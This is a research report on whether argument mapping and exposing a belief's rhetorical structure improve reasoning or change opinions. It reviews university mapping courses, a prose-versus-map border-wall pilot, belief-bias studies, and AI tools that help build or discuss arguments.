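# Does exposing the rhetorical structure of a belief change anyone's mind?

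## What it means to expose the structure of a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument roughly as a group of claims in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. This definition fits both a proof in geometry and a letter to a newspaper. Most people can offer an argument for most of what they believe, but they rarely set it out in full. They leave out premises they expect listeners to share, run separate reasons together, and choose words that are persuasive in themselves.

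To expose the rhetorical structure of a belief is to write down its premises, the inferences that lead from them to the conclusion, and the rhetorical techniques used to support it. A rhetorical technique is a way of making a claim persuasive that an observer can describe without saying what the claim is about, such as an appeal to authority or a false choice. People have studied such techniques since at least Aristotle, who wrote a book on deceptive arguments. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a scheme for analyzing everyday arguments that teachers still use. More recently, teachers have turned to diagramming software, psychologists to short training exercises, and AI developers to chatbots that question or explain. They all expect these methods to help people think better, though they do not all mean the same thing by "better".

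### One belief, taken apart

Suppose a resident stands up at a public meeting and says:

> Our city should close its nuclear plant. It is forty years old. Its electricity costs more than wind power from the coast. Do we shut it down now, or do we wait for our own Chernobyl?

The conclusion comes first. The next two sentences are stated premises, and they belong to separate reasons, because the cost of the electricity would support closing the plant even if the plant were new. The closing question is neither true nor false, so it is not a premise.

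Something is missing between "it is forty years old" and "should close". Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a guide for teachers, give two rules for finding it. Under the "Rabbit Rule" nothing may come out of a hat: every term in the conclusion must also occur in a premise. "Should close" does not occur in the premise about age, so the missing premise must contain it. Under the "Holding Hands Rule" any term left over must occur in at least two premises. "Forty years old" occurs in only one, so the missing premise needs that as well. Put the two together and the result is something like "a city should close a nuclear plant once it is forty years old". This is an implicit premise, a claim that the argument needs but does not state. (The reason from cost has one too, and the same rules recover it.)

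Spoken aloud, the premise about forty-year-old plants slips past. On paper it looks doubtful, and somebody will object that engineers can replace the parts that wear out. An argument map is a diagram of all this. It shows a conclusion, the premises offered for it, the objections to it, and which supports or attacks which. In outline form the resident's map looks like this:

- Conclusion: The city should close its nuclear plant.
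  - Reason from age: The plant is forty years old, and (unstated) a city should close a nuclear plant once it is forty years old.
    - Objection to the unstated premise: Engineers can replace the parts that wear out, so a plant can run safely for longer.
  - Reason from cost: The plant's electricity costs more than wind power from the coast.

If the objection succeeds, the reason from age no longer supports anything, while the reason from cost stands exactly where it did.

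The map does not show how strong either reason is. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, the psychologist Hahn (2020) criticizes Toulmin's scheme for the same omission. The scheme sorts an argument into a claim, data, a "warrant" linking the two, backing for the warrant, rebuttals and qualifiers. An argument can have all of these parts and still give its conclusion no support.

The map shows logical structure, meaning which claims support which. The Chernobyl question is missing from it because the question is a rhetorical technique, used to make the case persuasive. It poses a false choice, since it leaves out repairing the plant or closing it in ten years, and "our own Chernobyl" is loaded wording. A defender of the plant could use the same technique to argue the opposite by asking, "Do we keep it running, or do we sit in the dark?", so spotting the technique does not settle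 whether the plant should close. Logic and rhetoric blur in places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many fallacies (arguments that look sound but are not) have reasonable counterparts. For example, pointing out that an engineer works for the plant's owner is irrelevant if anyone can check the engineer's calculation, but highly relevant if the audience has to take the engineer's word for it.

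Neither the map nor a list of techniques shows why the resident holds the belief. She may have picked it up from parents who marched against nuclear power in the 1980s, and looked up the wind prices only last Tuesday. Her stated reasons could be true and well arranged yet have played no part in forming the belief. Psychologists use two terms for how this happens. Myside bias is the tendency to find, produce and rate arguments in favour of what one already believes, as when she searched for the price of wind power but never for the price of backup on calm days. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, for instance because all her friends have reached it.

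### Five outcomes, and how to size them

An exercise that lays out the resident's argument could affect her in several ways, and evidence of one effect does not establish the others.

| Outcome | What it is | What it would look like in the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Finding the premises, gaps and inferences in an argument | She spots the unstated premise about age |
| Fairness | Rating the other side's arguments by the standard she applies to her own | She grants that the objection about replacing parts is a good one |
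| Belief change | A shift in how strongly she holds the claim, measured before and after | Her confidence that the plant should close falls |
| Accuracy | A match between her judgment and the right answer | Her estimate of the plant's running costs gets closer to the true figure |
| Ammunition | Arguments or labels that she uses to defend a belief without examining it | She calls her opponent's next point a "false choice" and leaves her own question alone |

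A student can draw flawless maps without changing any of her opinions, or change her mind and end up further from the truth. Accuracy is the hardest of the five to study in politics, because there is often no established answer to check against. Drawing on research into group problem-solving, the philosopher Dutilh Novaes reports in *Can arguments change minds?* that discussion among peers clearly helps with problems that have a single right answer, such as those in mathematics. There is no conclusive evidence that it reliably helps with questions of value, which are more common in ordinary life.

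Researchers often report the size of a change as an effect size, written d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out individual scores are. Suppose two classes take the same reasoning test, and the class that practised mapping averages 68 points while the other averages 60. If the standard deviation is 10 points in both classes, d is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average student in the mapping class did better than about 79% of the other class. Davies and colleagues cite a gain of about this size in critical thinking scores for intensive mapping courses. Those scores measure skill, so they don't show what happened to the students' beliefs.

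### How far a mind should move

Suppose the exercise convinces the resident that her reason from age is worthless. How much confidence should she lose?

Hahn measures the strength of an argument by how much it should change a belief, and calculates that change with Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs given evidence. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In one of Hahn's examples, the claim is that a drug is safe, and the evidence is the statement "No side effects have been found in clinical trials." If nobody has run a trial, the statement would be just as true of a dangerous drug, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should not change.

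To apply this to the plant, the claim has to be something true or false, so let it be "closing the plant would leave the city's residents better off". Imagine that the resident began with even odds, 1 to 1. Let the reason from age have a likelihood ratio of 3 and the reason from cost a ratio of 2, and let the two be independent. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

1 × 3 × 2 = 6, or odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

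Now the reason from age collapses and its ratio drops to 1:

1 × 1 × 2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The resident should lose 19 percentage points of confidence and still think that closure is probably right. Returning to 50% would mean discarding the reason from cost, which nobody has challenged. Falling below 50% would mean treating a bad argument for closure as evidence against closure. Davies and colleagues see students make this second mistake when they read arguments in prose. The students count the errors on each side and decide that the side with more must be wrong. The resident should fall below 50% only if someone gives her evidence against closure, for instance that the city would burn coal instead.

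How far someone should move also depends on where she started. A resident who began at 9 to 1 in favour of closure would be at 54 to 1 (98%) with both reasons and 18 to 1 (95%) with only the reason from cost. A researcher who saw her move three points might well call her stubborn, although she had calculated correctly. She should move further than the multiplication implies if both reasons came from the same pamphlet and the mistake about age shows that its author was careless, because in that case the reasons were never independent.

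Experimenters rarely know what odds and ratios a given participant would assign, so they can seldom work out how far that person should shift. The rule also doesn't check whether those inputs are correct. As Hahn points out, probability theory, like logic, tests whether beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether the premises are true. Even with these limits, the rule is enough to reject scoring an intervention by how many points people moved, because a large shift may be an overreaction or a response to an argument that merely sounded good. Social psychologists often pick the "strong" arguments for their experiments by asking a test group, and Hahn objects that this establishes which arguments the group found strong, not whether the group was right.

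### The doubt that arguments move anyone

That arithmetic assumes that the resident's confidence rested on her reasons. John Stuart Mill thought in *On Liberty* (1859) that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". Much of the later evidence is less encouraging. People who meet evidence against an entrenched belief tend to avoid it or discredit its source, especially when the belief is part of their identity, and groups often hold more extreme views after a discussion than before it. *Does argumentation change minds?* (Santibáñez, 2024) gives myside bias as a main reason for doubt. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites laboratory experiments in which good arguments do persuade, as well as research on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. That research suggests that changing minds there is hard, but that facts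 and evidence can help.

Dutilh Novaes tries to account for both sets of findings by proposing that an argument has to pass through three stages. It must first get a person's attention. The person must then judge the source worth engaging with, which depends largely on whether the source seems competent and well-meaning. The person weighs the content only after that. Someone who suspects drug companies of bad motives may therefore never weigh an argument for vaccination, however good it is. On this view, people who distrust the company that owns the plant could ignore its map of the case for keeping the plant open, even if the map were flawless.

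Her two main examples are people who left extreme movements. Both came to trust the people they argued with before the arguments changed their minds. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals with anti-gay signs, and the opposing views she met at school had not swayed her. Around the time she joined Twitter in 2009, she already doubted some of the church's predictions about the end of the world, and she looked for answers on the site. Over the next three years, long arguments with people she came to like led her to question the church's other teachings, and she left in 2012. Derek Black, raised as an heir to the American white supremacist movement, was shunned at college by nearly everyone except some Jewish students who invited him to Shabbat dinners. Over a year or two, they went through his studies on race and IQ with him one at a time, until he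 had given up all of them.

Hill, in *The Relevance of Belief Outsourcing to Whether Arguments Can Change Minds*, replies that trust alone could explain both stories, even if the arguments had no effect. He borrows from the philosopher Neil Levy the idea that people unconsciously adopt the beliefs of those they regard as similar to themselves, honest or expert, including beliefs about which reasons are good. Black would then have changed his mind because of his new friendships, while sincerely believing that the statistics had persuaded him. Hill claims only that the evidence fits this reading, and Dutilh Novaes herself concedes that people often cannot tell what changed their minds. Hill's doubt about such self-reports also applies to *Just the Facts* (2026), in which conspiracy believers whose belief fell after talking with an AI credited its facts and logic far more than its trustworthiness.

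An experiment can provide better evidence than testimony by keeping the argument fixed and changing the social signal that comes with it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, did this with American partisans, using 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The messages still persuaded them about as much as they persuaded participants who weren't told this, according to MIT Sloan, where Tappin was a researcher. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, re-ran the analysis and the result held up.

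This counts against the view that loyalty simply overrides argument. It counts less against Dutilh Novaes's view, because people who take a survey have already agreed to read what the researchers show them, and they can know that their leader disagrees with a message without distrusting whoever wrote it. Opinions on two dozen policies are also easier to give up than the creed a person was raised in.

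The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes more recent work by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague. They found that people who received clear information about a policy relied less on their party's position. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. A map of the resident's own argument gives her more to work with than encouragement to think harder, but it contains no new facts about reactors or the price of wind.

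## A university course in argument mapping

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton each spent a semester drawing maps of other people's arguments. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared them with 56 first-year students who followed the normal curriculum without the course. Many earlier studies of mapping courses had tested only the students who took them, so they could not show how much those students would have improved anyway.

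### A week in the seminar

Each class had fifteen students and met for about three hours a week. Students worked in groups of two or three on excerpts from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" or David Lewis's "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", and tried to draw each argument on screen. A green bracket labeled "because" joined premises that together support a conclusion, a red one labeled "however" held an objection, and a dashed border showed an implicit premise. Three instructors circulated to help but rarely explained the reading. Students got through three or four excerpts in a typical session.

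The students did the same at home with new texts. For the first four weeks they filled in blanks in half-finished maps, with less help as they went on, and then started from an empty screen. They reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on these problem sets and rated them 4.1 out of 5 for difficulty. The instructors used the ratings to keep each new set at about 4. Students got advice on their drafts at a weekly help session and revised them before handing them in. They then received written comments, often with a model map, but no grade, because the instructors thought a grade would distract from the comments.

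One common mistake was to draw two premises that depend on each other as separate reasons. In the argument about the nuclear plant, this would mean drawing "the plant is forty years old" and "a city should close a nuclear plant once it is forty years old" as independent reasons for closure. The map would then show each premise as supporting closure even if the other were refuted, when neither supports it alone.

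### Test scores and essays

The main test was the Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which has multiple-choice questions about short arguments. Each student took one version at the start of the semester and another 85 days later, and half took the two versions in the opposite order in case one was harder. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, compared with 0.48 more for the comparison students. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as d = 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

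Their other figures suggest a more modest effect. The comparison group started 1.5 questions ahead (17.4 right against 15.9), and students tended to improve by about 0.4 of a question less for each extra question they had right at the start. The different starting points therefore account for about 0.6 of the 2.1-question gap in improvement. The remaining 1.5 questions are still far more than chance would explain. Cullen and colleagues also got the 0.71 by dividing the gap by the spread of the students' gains, about 3 questions, rather than the spread of their scores, which was 4.1. Dividing by the spread of scores, as in the earlier example of the two classes, gives a d of about 0.5, or about 0.4 after allowing for the different starting points. That is a respectable result for one semester, but Cullen and colleagues are generous in calling the effect "large".

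Princeton's enrolment rules prevented the researchers from assigning students to the seminar at random. To partly make up for this, they recruited comparison students mainly from freshmen who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place. The two groups planned similar majors and reported similar entrance exam scores. They may still have differed in how hard they tried on the second test, because the seminar students had just finished a course they rated 4.9 out of 5, while most of the comparison students were taking part for $20.

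Cullen and colleagues also compared essays from a seminar class and a large introductory philosophy lecture course, which had the same readings and essay topics for one unit. A grader who knew neither the writers' identities nor the hypothesis scored all 15 seminar essays and a random 44 from the lecture course on nine-point scales. The seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments, against 5.8 for the others, and did better on structure and on presenting the arguments accurately. The overall difference was d = 0.87, but with only 15 seminar essays the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48. There was also no earlier essay to compare with, so the seminar may have attracted better writers. Still, it is encouraging that the essay and multiple-choice results agree in direction, since the two tests are so different.

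### The wider record

The best-known earlier courses were at the University of Melbourne. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who co-wrote the guide containing the Rabbit Rule, built a first-year course there around mapping software. One of its simplest exercises used an internet post arguing that the United States had not declared war on Al Qaeda, because states declare war on other states and Al Qaeda isn't one. The course was based on a theory from research on musicians and athletes that expertise comes from "deliberate practice", meaning long, graded, supervised exercise aimed at improvement.

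Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, tested 232 students before and after the course with the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. The average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4, a gain of 0.80 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group, so van Gelder and his co-authors used other studies to estimate that students would have gained about 0.3 standard deviations in a semester anyway, which leaves about 0.5 for the course.

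*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007), a master's thesis that pooled 52 studies, put the ordinary gain lower, at 0.12 a semester. Traditional critical thinking courses in philosophy departments produced a gain of 0.34, courses with argument mapping 0.68, and those with the most mapping practice 0.78. The thesis's totals add up only if the seven results behind the 0.78 are also among the ten behind the 0.68, so the difference between these two figures is weaker evidence than it seems that more practice brings more gain. Van Gelder supervised the thesis, and the heavy-practice courses used the method he had developed. He later counted 26 before-and-after studies of mapping courses, many of them unpublished. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) gives an average gain of 0.7 for all of them, and 0.85 for the 15 in which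 mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors.

The usual benchmark for critical thinking teaching of every kind is the work of the education researcher Philip Abrami and colleagues. Their 2008 meta-analysis of 117 studies found an average effect of 0.34, which van Gelder cites as evidence that mapping is about twice as effective. Their 2015 update used 341 studies of better quality and found an average of 0.30, according to TUM Clearinghouse's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*. That figure is the difference between students who had the teaching and students who didn't, whereas van Gelder's 0.7 is the whole gain from start to finish. Subtracting the roughly 0.1 that students gain just by being at university leaves mapping courses at about 0.6, still well above 0.30.

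*Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument visualization in higher education, found few large controlled experiments. It classed 34 as quasi-experimental, which generally means the researchers did not assign students to groups at random. More than half had fewer than 50 participants. Van Gelder himself wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomized trial comparing a mapping course with an otherwise similar course without maps.

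### A more flattering test

Most of the large gains were on the California test, and Cullen and colleagues give reasons to distrust it. Its questions do not measure a single ability well. Its two versions differ in difficulty and share some identical or nearly identical questions, so a student who takes one version and later the other may remember some of the answers.

They cite studies by Neil Thomason, also at Melbourne, and his colleagues in which students took both tests. The gains on the LSAT were about a third as large as those on the California test. If that ratio held everywhere, Melbourne's 0.80 would shrink to less than 0.3. The ratio is uncertain, though, because the studies were small. *Two Dependent Groups*, the documentation for a dataset taken from them, gives group sizes from 7 to 39.

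The Princeton result matters more than its size suggests because it came from the harder test. The Princeton students also did far more work, about 100 hours of classes and problem sets over twelve weeks. The Melbourne students logged an average of 10 hours in the mapping software, in addition to other work for the course.

### Maps, practice or feedback

Besides drawing maps, the Princeton students spent those 100 hours on difficult texts, argued about them in small groups, and received individual comments every week. The comparison students had none of this, so the study cannot show how much the maps themselves contributed, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

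At Monash University, also in Melbourne, Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009) came closer to an answer in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*. They kept one critical thinking course as constant as they could over five semesters and changed the exercises. In one version, students highlighted a sentence in a text and clicked a button to label it a conclusion or a premise, and the program immediately showed a green tick or a red cross. In another, they drew maps with the Melbourne software, which did not mark their work. In a third, which had no maps, the lecturer stopped to ask a multiple-choice question, and if the class disagreed, students tried to persuade their neighbours before voting again.

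| Version of the Monash course | Students | Gain on the California test |
|---|---|---|
| Maps with automated feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Questions argued out between neighbours, no maps | 40 | 0.40 |
| Maps without automated feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises against myside bias | 49 | 0.14 |

Students who mapped arguments without automated feedback did barely better than those in the standard course, while students who argued with a neighbour did almost as well as those who mapped with feedback. The groups were small, and each version ran in a different semester with different students, so Butchart and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the differences. If the pattern is real, the benefit came from finding out quickly that an answer was wrong.

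Van Gelder had already replied to disappointing results like these in December 2006, when he wrote that his method combined mapping software with a lot of practice, and that the practice mattered more. Other universities, short of staff time, kept the software but dropped most of the practice. He argued that their students' smaller gains showed only that mapping is not a "magic bullet". The Monash students partly fit his description. Those with automated feedback spent 5 to 7 hours on their maps over the semester, compared with 10 at Melbourne.

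The reply is reasonable but hard to refute, because unless someone states in advance how many hours are enough, a critic can always blame a poor result on too little practice. Direct evidence that hours matter is modest. Among 124 Melbourne students with usable computer records, the correlation between hours of practice and improvement was 0.31, so differences in practice account for about a tenth of the variation in improvement. Students also chose how much to practise, and the keener ones may have improved for other reasons.

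If practice is the main ingredient, it also becomes less clear what the maps are for. Van Gelder's answer is that an hour spent on maps is better practice than an hour spent on prose. To test this, someone would have to give two groups the same texts, hours and feedback, and let only one of them draw. None of these course studies did so. (An experiment that showed people a single argument about a border wall, either as prose or as a map, isolates the diagram but involves no course.)

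Other research on teaching gives some reason to suspect that maps are not essential. Abrami and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.57, in 19 studies of teaching that combined realistic problems with discussion and individual mentoring. The Princeton seminar included plenty of discussion and mentoring, and its effect of 0.4 to 0.5 was no larger. Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, reports that the largest gains have come mainly from courses in computer-assisted mapping, but adds that two meta-analyses favour specially trained instructors who combine discussion and coaching with the teaching of an ordinary subject. Maps may still help a teacher give good feedback, because they show where a student has misread an argument. They would then be useful to a course like Princeton's without producing most of its effect.

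### The students' own opinions

All the main results above concern skill, the first of the five outcomes. LSAT questions test what follows from a passage or what it assumes, not whether the passage is true, so a high score is not evidence of accurate beliefs about the world. The Princeton grader's accuracy scores measured whether essays presented a philosopher's argument correctly. This is part of treating an opponent fairly, but nobody checked whether students did it equally well for arguments they liked and arguments they disliked.

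None of these studies reports measuring whether students changed their minds about the questions they analysed. A student who opposed abortion and mapped Thomson's defence of it could have finished the week less sure of her view, more sure of it, or just better at rebutting Thomson. Researchers could have checked quickly by asking students for their views before and after. The closest thing to a change of mind in the Princeton results is that four times as many seminar students planned to major in philosophy at the end as at the start.

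The rest of the literature has the same gap. Álvarez Ortiz counted only tests of critical thinking ability and left out measures of students' attitudes to it. Abrami and colleagues did include the disposition to think critically, roughly a willingness to question things, and found an effect of 0.23 in 25 studies. But a person can become more willing to question things in general without revising any particular belief. *Charting the field* lists tests, maps, essays, surveys, presentations and interviews among the outcomes used. It has no category for belief change, though about half of the 45 studies looked at people's perceptions of the software.

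The Monash exercises against myside bias came closest to exposing the structure of a belief, because students had to criticise arguments for their own position and suggest evidence against it, rather than map a stranger's essay. But the researchers then gave them the California test, which measures whether people can analyse an argument, not whether they are willing to doubt their own. The low gain of 0.14 is therefore weak evidence of whether the exercises worked. Van Gelder seems to have seen the distinction. His *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2005) offers teachers six lessons from cognitive science, and lists the value of diagrams separately from the warning that students are prone to "belief preservation", or holding on to what they already think.

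The Princeton students also worked on arguments that other people had written. Cullen and colleagues hope later studies will look at students who use maps to build arguments of their own. Until then, even the evidence on skill doesn't directly cover the resident at the public meeting, who would have to map a case she had made herself and perhaps cared about.

### A map in seconds

An AI model can now turn a pasted editorial into an argument map in a few seconds, but we shouldn't expect such a tool to produce the gains that these courses did. The Princeton students drew a map, found out what was wrong with it and drew it again, week after week. Someone who asks an AI for the finished map skips that practice.

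The map may still help that person follow the editorial. Van Gelder distinguishes thinking better on the task at hand from learning a lasting skill, and a tool could help with the first without teaching the second. But the user would have to trust the map or be able to check it, and checking is difficult. Van Gelder notes that even philosophers can find mapping a short text surprisingly hard, and Butchart and colleagues point out that an argument often has more than one correct map. An untrained user would find it hard to notice that the AI has joined two independent reasons, or supplied an implicit premise that the writer would reject.

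A tool that let users draw a map first and then commented on it would be closer to what worked, as would an AI writing tutor that asks questions before it offers answers. Such a tool could also ease the shortage of people who can give skilled feedback, which van Gelder regards as a main obstacle to wider use of mapping. The Monash program could mark only texts that a lecturer had mapped in advance, and its only feedback was a tick or a cross. An AI model could comment on any text and explain what had gone wrong. Users would still have to put in the time. At Monash, 5 to 7 hours of practice on top of a semester's course were associated with a gain of 0.45 on the more favorable of the two tests.

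## The same political argument shown as prose and as a map

The Princeton students drew maps for a semester, but the researchers did not report whether anyone's opinions had changed. Simon Cullen, who led that study, and Vidushi Sharma looked for changes of opinion in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*. They skipped the teaching and showed people a finished map of an argument that many were inclined to reject. Their study tests this report's question more directly than any course does, but it is a small, unpublished pilot.

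### One argument in two formats

The participants were North Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These workers lean liberal, so Cullen and Sharma chose the proposed wall on the US border with Mexico as the topic to see how people react to an argument for a conclusion they oppose. They adapted the argument from Hrishikesh Joshi's essay in the magazine *Aeon*, "There's no moral difference between a wall and a migrant visa".

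Before reading the argument, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they supported a wall, how morally bad they considered the people on the other side, how confident they felt in their views, and how happy the idea of a wall made them. They also took a short test of cognitive reflection, meaning the habit of questioning one's first reaction. Each participant was then randomly assigned to read the argument as prose or as a map. The map had the same content and added only colours, lines and shapes to show which claims supported which. A comprehension quiz with bonus pay encouraged careful reading. Afterwards, participants repeated the four ratings and judged how intelligent the argument was.

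### Fairer ratings and a small shift in support

Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but this gap disappeared among people who saw the map. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument as more intelligent than opponents who read the prose did (d = 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1). The effect of format on the gap had a p-value of .001, so if format made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up in about one study in a thousand.

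That result concerns fairness, and the change in belief was much smaller. Opponents' support for the wall rose by 0.28 points after the map and 0.06 after the prose, as if 28 of every 100 opponents had moved up one point after the map and 6 after the prose. The difference is d = 0.42, with an interval from 0 to 0.84. As at Princeton, this d looks large for such a small shift, probably because Cullen and Sharma divided by the spread of people's changes, and most people hardly changed.

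Readers can reasonably rate an argument more highly and barely change their view. An opponent can grant that the argument is clever and still think the wall would be a waste of money. If Joshi's title sums up the argument, a reader who accepts that walls and visas are morally alike could just as consistently turn against visa restrictions, a change that none of the four ratings would measure.

Among opponents who scored low on cognitive reflection, the map also seemed to soften moral judgments of wall supporters compared with the prose (d = 0.87). High scorers showed no such difference. The finding is fragile because its interval runs from 0.20 to 1.53, which implies only about 20 low-scoring opponents in each format.

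Cullen and Sharma also tested format, cognitive reflection, prior hostility to the other political camp and the combinations of the three against all four ratings, both as final scores and as changes. That makes up to 56 tests, of which two or three would come out "significant" by luck alone. The moral badness result (p = .03) could easily be one of them. The intelligence result is much harder to attribute to luck, although the intelligence rating is not among the measures in the analysis they describe.

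### A diagram with no argument in it

The look of a diagram doesn't seem to be enough to produce the map's effect. Cullen and Sharma tested this by moving the claims around the map without regard to logic, so that it still looked like an argument map but contained no argument. Opponents gave the jumbled map an average of 3.6 for intelligence, and supporters gave it 4.8. The gap between the camps had returned, and the jumbled map did not differ significantly from the prose on any measure.

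The jumbled map was a clever control, but it was incomplete because Cullen and Sharma never compared it directly with the real map, only with the prose. Their statistics imply about 90 people per format, roughly half of them opponents, so they could have missed a moderate difference. A jumbled diagram is also confusing, and readers' irritation with it might have cancelled out any credit they gave it for looking clever.

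More surprisingly, supporters gave 4.8 to a page with no argument on it, and prose containing a real argument did not score detectably higher. If this holds up, many readers of the prose were rating the conclusion or the separate claims and taking little notice of how they fitted together.

### Too much to hold in mind

To explain this, Cullen and Sharma compare following an argument in prose to playing chess in one's head. Readers cannot hold all the parts of the argument in mind, so they judge a simplified version they make up as they go. Myside bias enters through the shortcuts they use to simplify. A map keeps all the parts on the page, so readers can judge the argument its author made.

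Independent evidence supports part of this. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) found that students who studied an argument as a map recalled more of it immediately afterwards than students who read it as text. But someone can remember an argument well and still judge it unfairly. The quiz in the border wall pilot could have shown whether the map helped people understand the argument, but Cullen and Sharma do not report the scores.

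Cullen and Sharma planned to test the explanation by adding to people's mental load, which researchers often do by having participants remember a string of digits while they read. They predict that the map's advantage would then shrink or vanish. But a distracted reader might need the map more, and the resulting increase in its advantage could also fit the theory. Varying the length and complexity of the argument would be a cleaner test. If overload causes the bias, a map should help a lot with a long, complicated argument and hardly at all with one short enough to hold in mind.

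Cullen and Sharma also meant to repeat the study with other arguments, but no replication seems to have followed.

### How much belief colours a rating

Research without maps gives a sense of how difficult the pilot's task is. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, asked Americans to rate the truth of political claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and the quality of arguments about them. The good arguments gave strong evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, their paper in *Cognition*, reports that people could tell good arguments from bad, but that their own beliefs affected their ratings more. In the first of three experiments, agreement with the claim affected ratings roughly three times as much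 as argument quality did, according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

As a check, the third experiment included inconsistent arguments, in which some of the evidence supported the conclusion and some opposed it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants still preferred the left-leaning version, and right-leaning participants still preferred the right-leaning one.

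The figure of three is at the high end. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) tested 152 people and found that moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed argument ratings by 1.95 points on a six-point scale. The difference between good arguments and appeals to authority was 1.45 points, so belief mattered only about a third more. The ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments are. The effect of belief also isn't always a mistake, because someone with good reason to reject a conclusion also has reason to suspect the evidence for it.

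These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether overload causes the bias. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, suggest that people sometimes rely on their beliefs when an argument is too complex to piece together, which is close to what Cullen and Sharma think. But in their data from 112 people, belief affected ratings of clear arguments about as much as ratings of inconsistent ones, and the 2024 study found the same. All the arguments in both studies were 75 words long. If overload were the main cause, belief should have had less effect on such short, clear arguments. Some of the bias probably has a source that diagrams can't remove.

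Showing these same arguments as maps would be worthwhile. One of the inconsistent arguments defends legal abortion partly by saying that abortion treats human lives as disposable, which a map would have to show as an objection. If maps make people fairer, they should widen the gap between ratings of good and inconsistent arguments, and narrow the gap between ratings from people who agree and people who disagree. The pilot used only one real argument, so it cannot show whether opponents became more discerning or just more generous.

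### Summaries and maps of online debates

A summary, like a map, can reduce a reader's effort. In a study led from Delft University of Technology, *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates* (2022), Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues showed 212 people a debate page with 18 short posts on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing a baby's sex. The posts made three arguments for a proposal and three against. Three of the four versions of the page also had a summary of the main points on each side, with different messages encouraging people to read it.

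The summaries had no detectable effect on how well people recalled arguments against their own view. There may have been little gap to close, since participants did about as well on opposing arguments (64% correct) as on supporting ones (68%). The test also measured memory imprecisely. People recognised 82.5% of the arguments that had appeared but rejected only 42.6% of those that had not, so many seem to have said yes whenever an argument sounded plausible.

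Opinions did soften, by 0.9 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale with a summary and by 0.6 without one. Rieger and her co-authors had not planned this comparison and treat it only as a lead for later work. They had also picked people with strong views, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, so the 0.6 may not reflect persuasion at all. The extra 0.3 to 0.5 with a summary is in the same direction as the border wall result, but it is weak support for maps because the summary listed points for and against without showing how any single argument works.

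Building a map during an argument is harder still. *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* (Morrell, Spada and Smith, 2022) reports a randomized experiment with more than 1,500 people who discussed online news. One platform had users build an argument map together, and another grouped their comments and survey answers visually. Neither significantly reduced negative feelings, which the researchers attributed to frustration with unfamiliar software. Cullen and Sharma had hoped that maps would calm readers' emotional reactions. A finished map might still do so, but having to learn a new tool during an argument adds to the mental effort that maps are supposed to reduce.

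### From maps to moderated conversations

Cullen's later work keeps the idea that bias often comes from the difficulty of reasoning, but replaces the finished map with a conversation. In *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*, Cullen and DiBella describe Sway, a chat platform that pairs students who disagree about a topic. An AI model called Guide joins each chat to ask hard questions, bring out implicit premises and point out inconsistencies. When a student writes something hostile, the platform suggests a more constructive way to make the same point.

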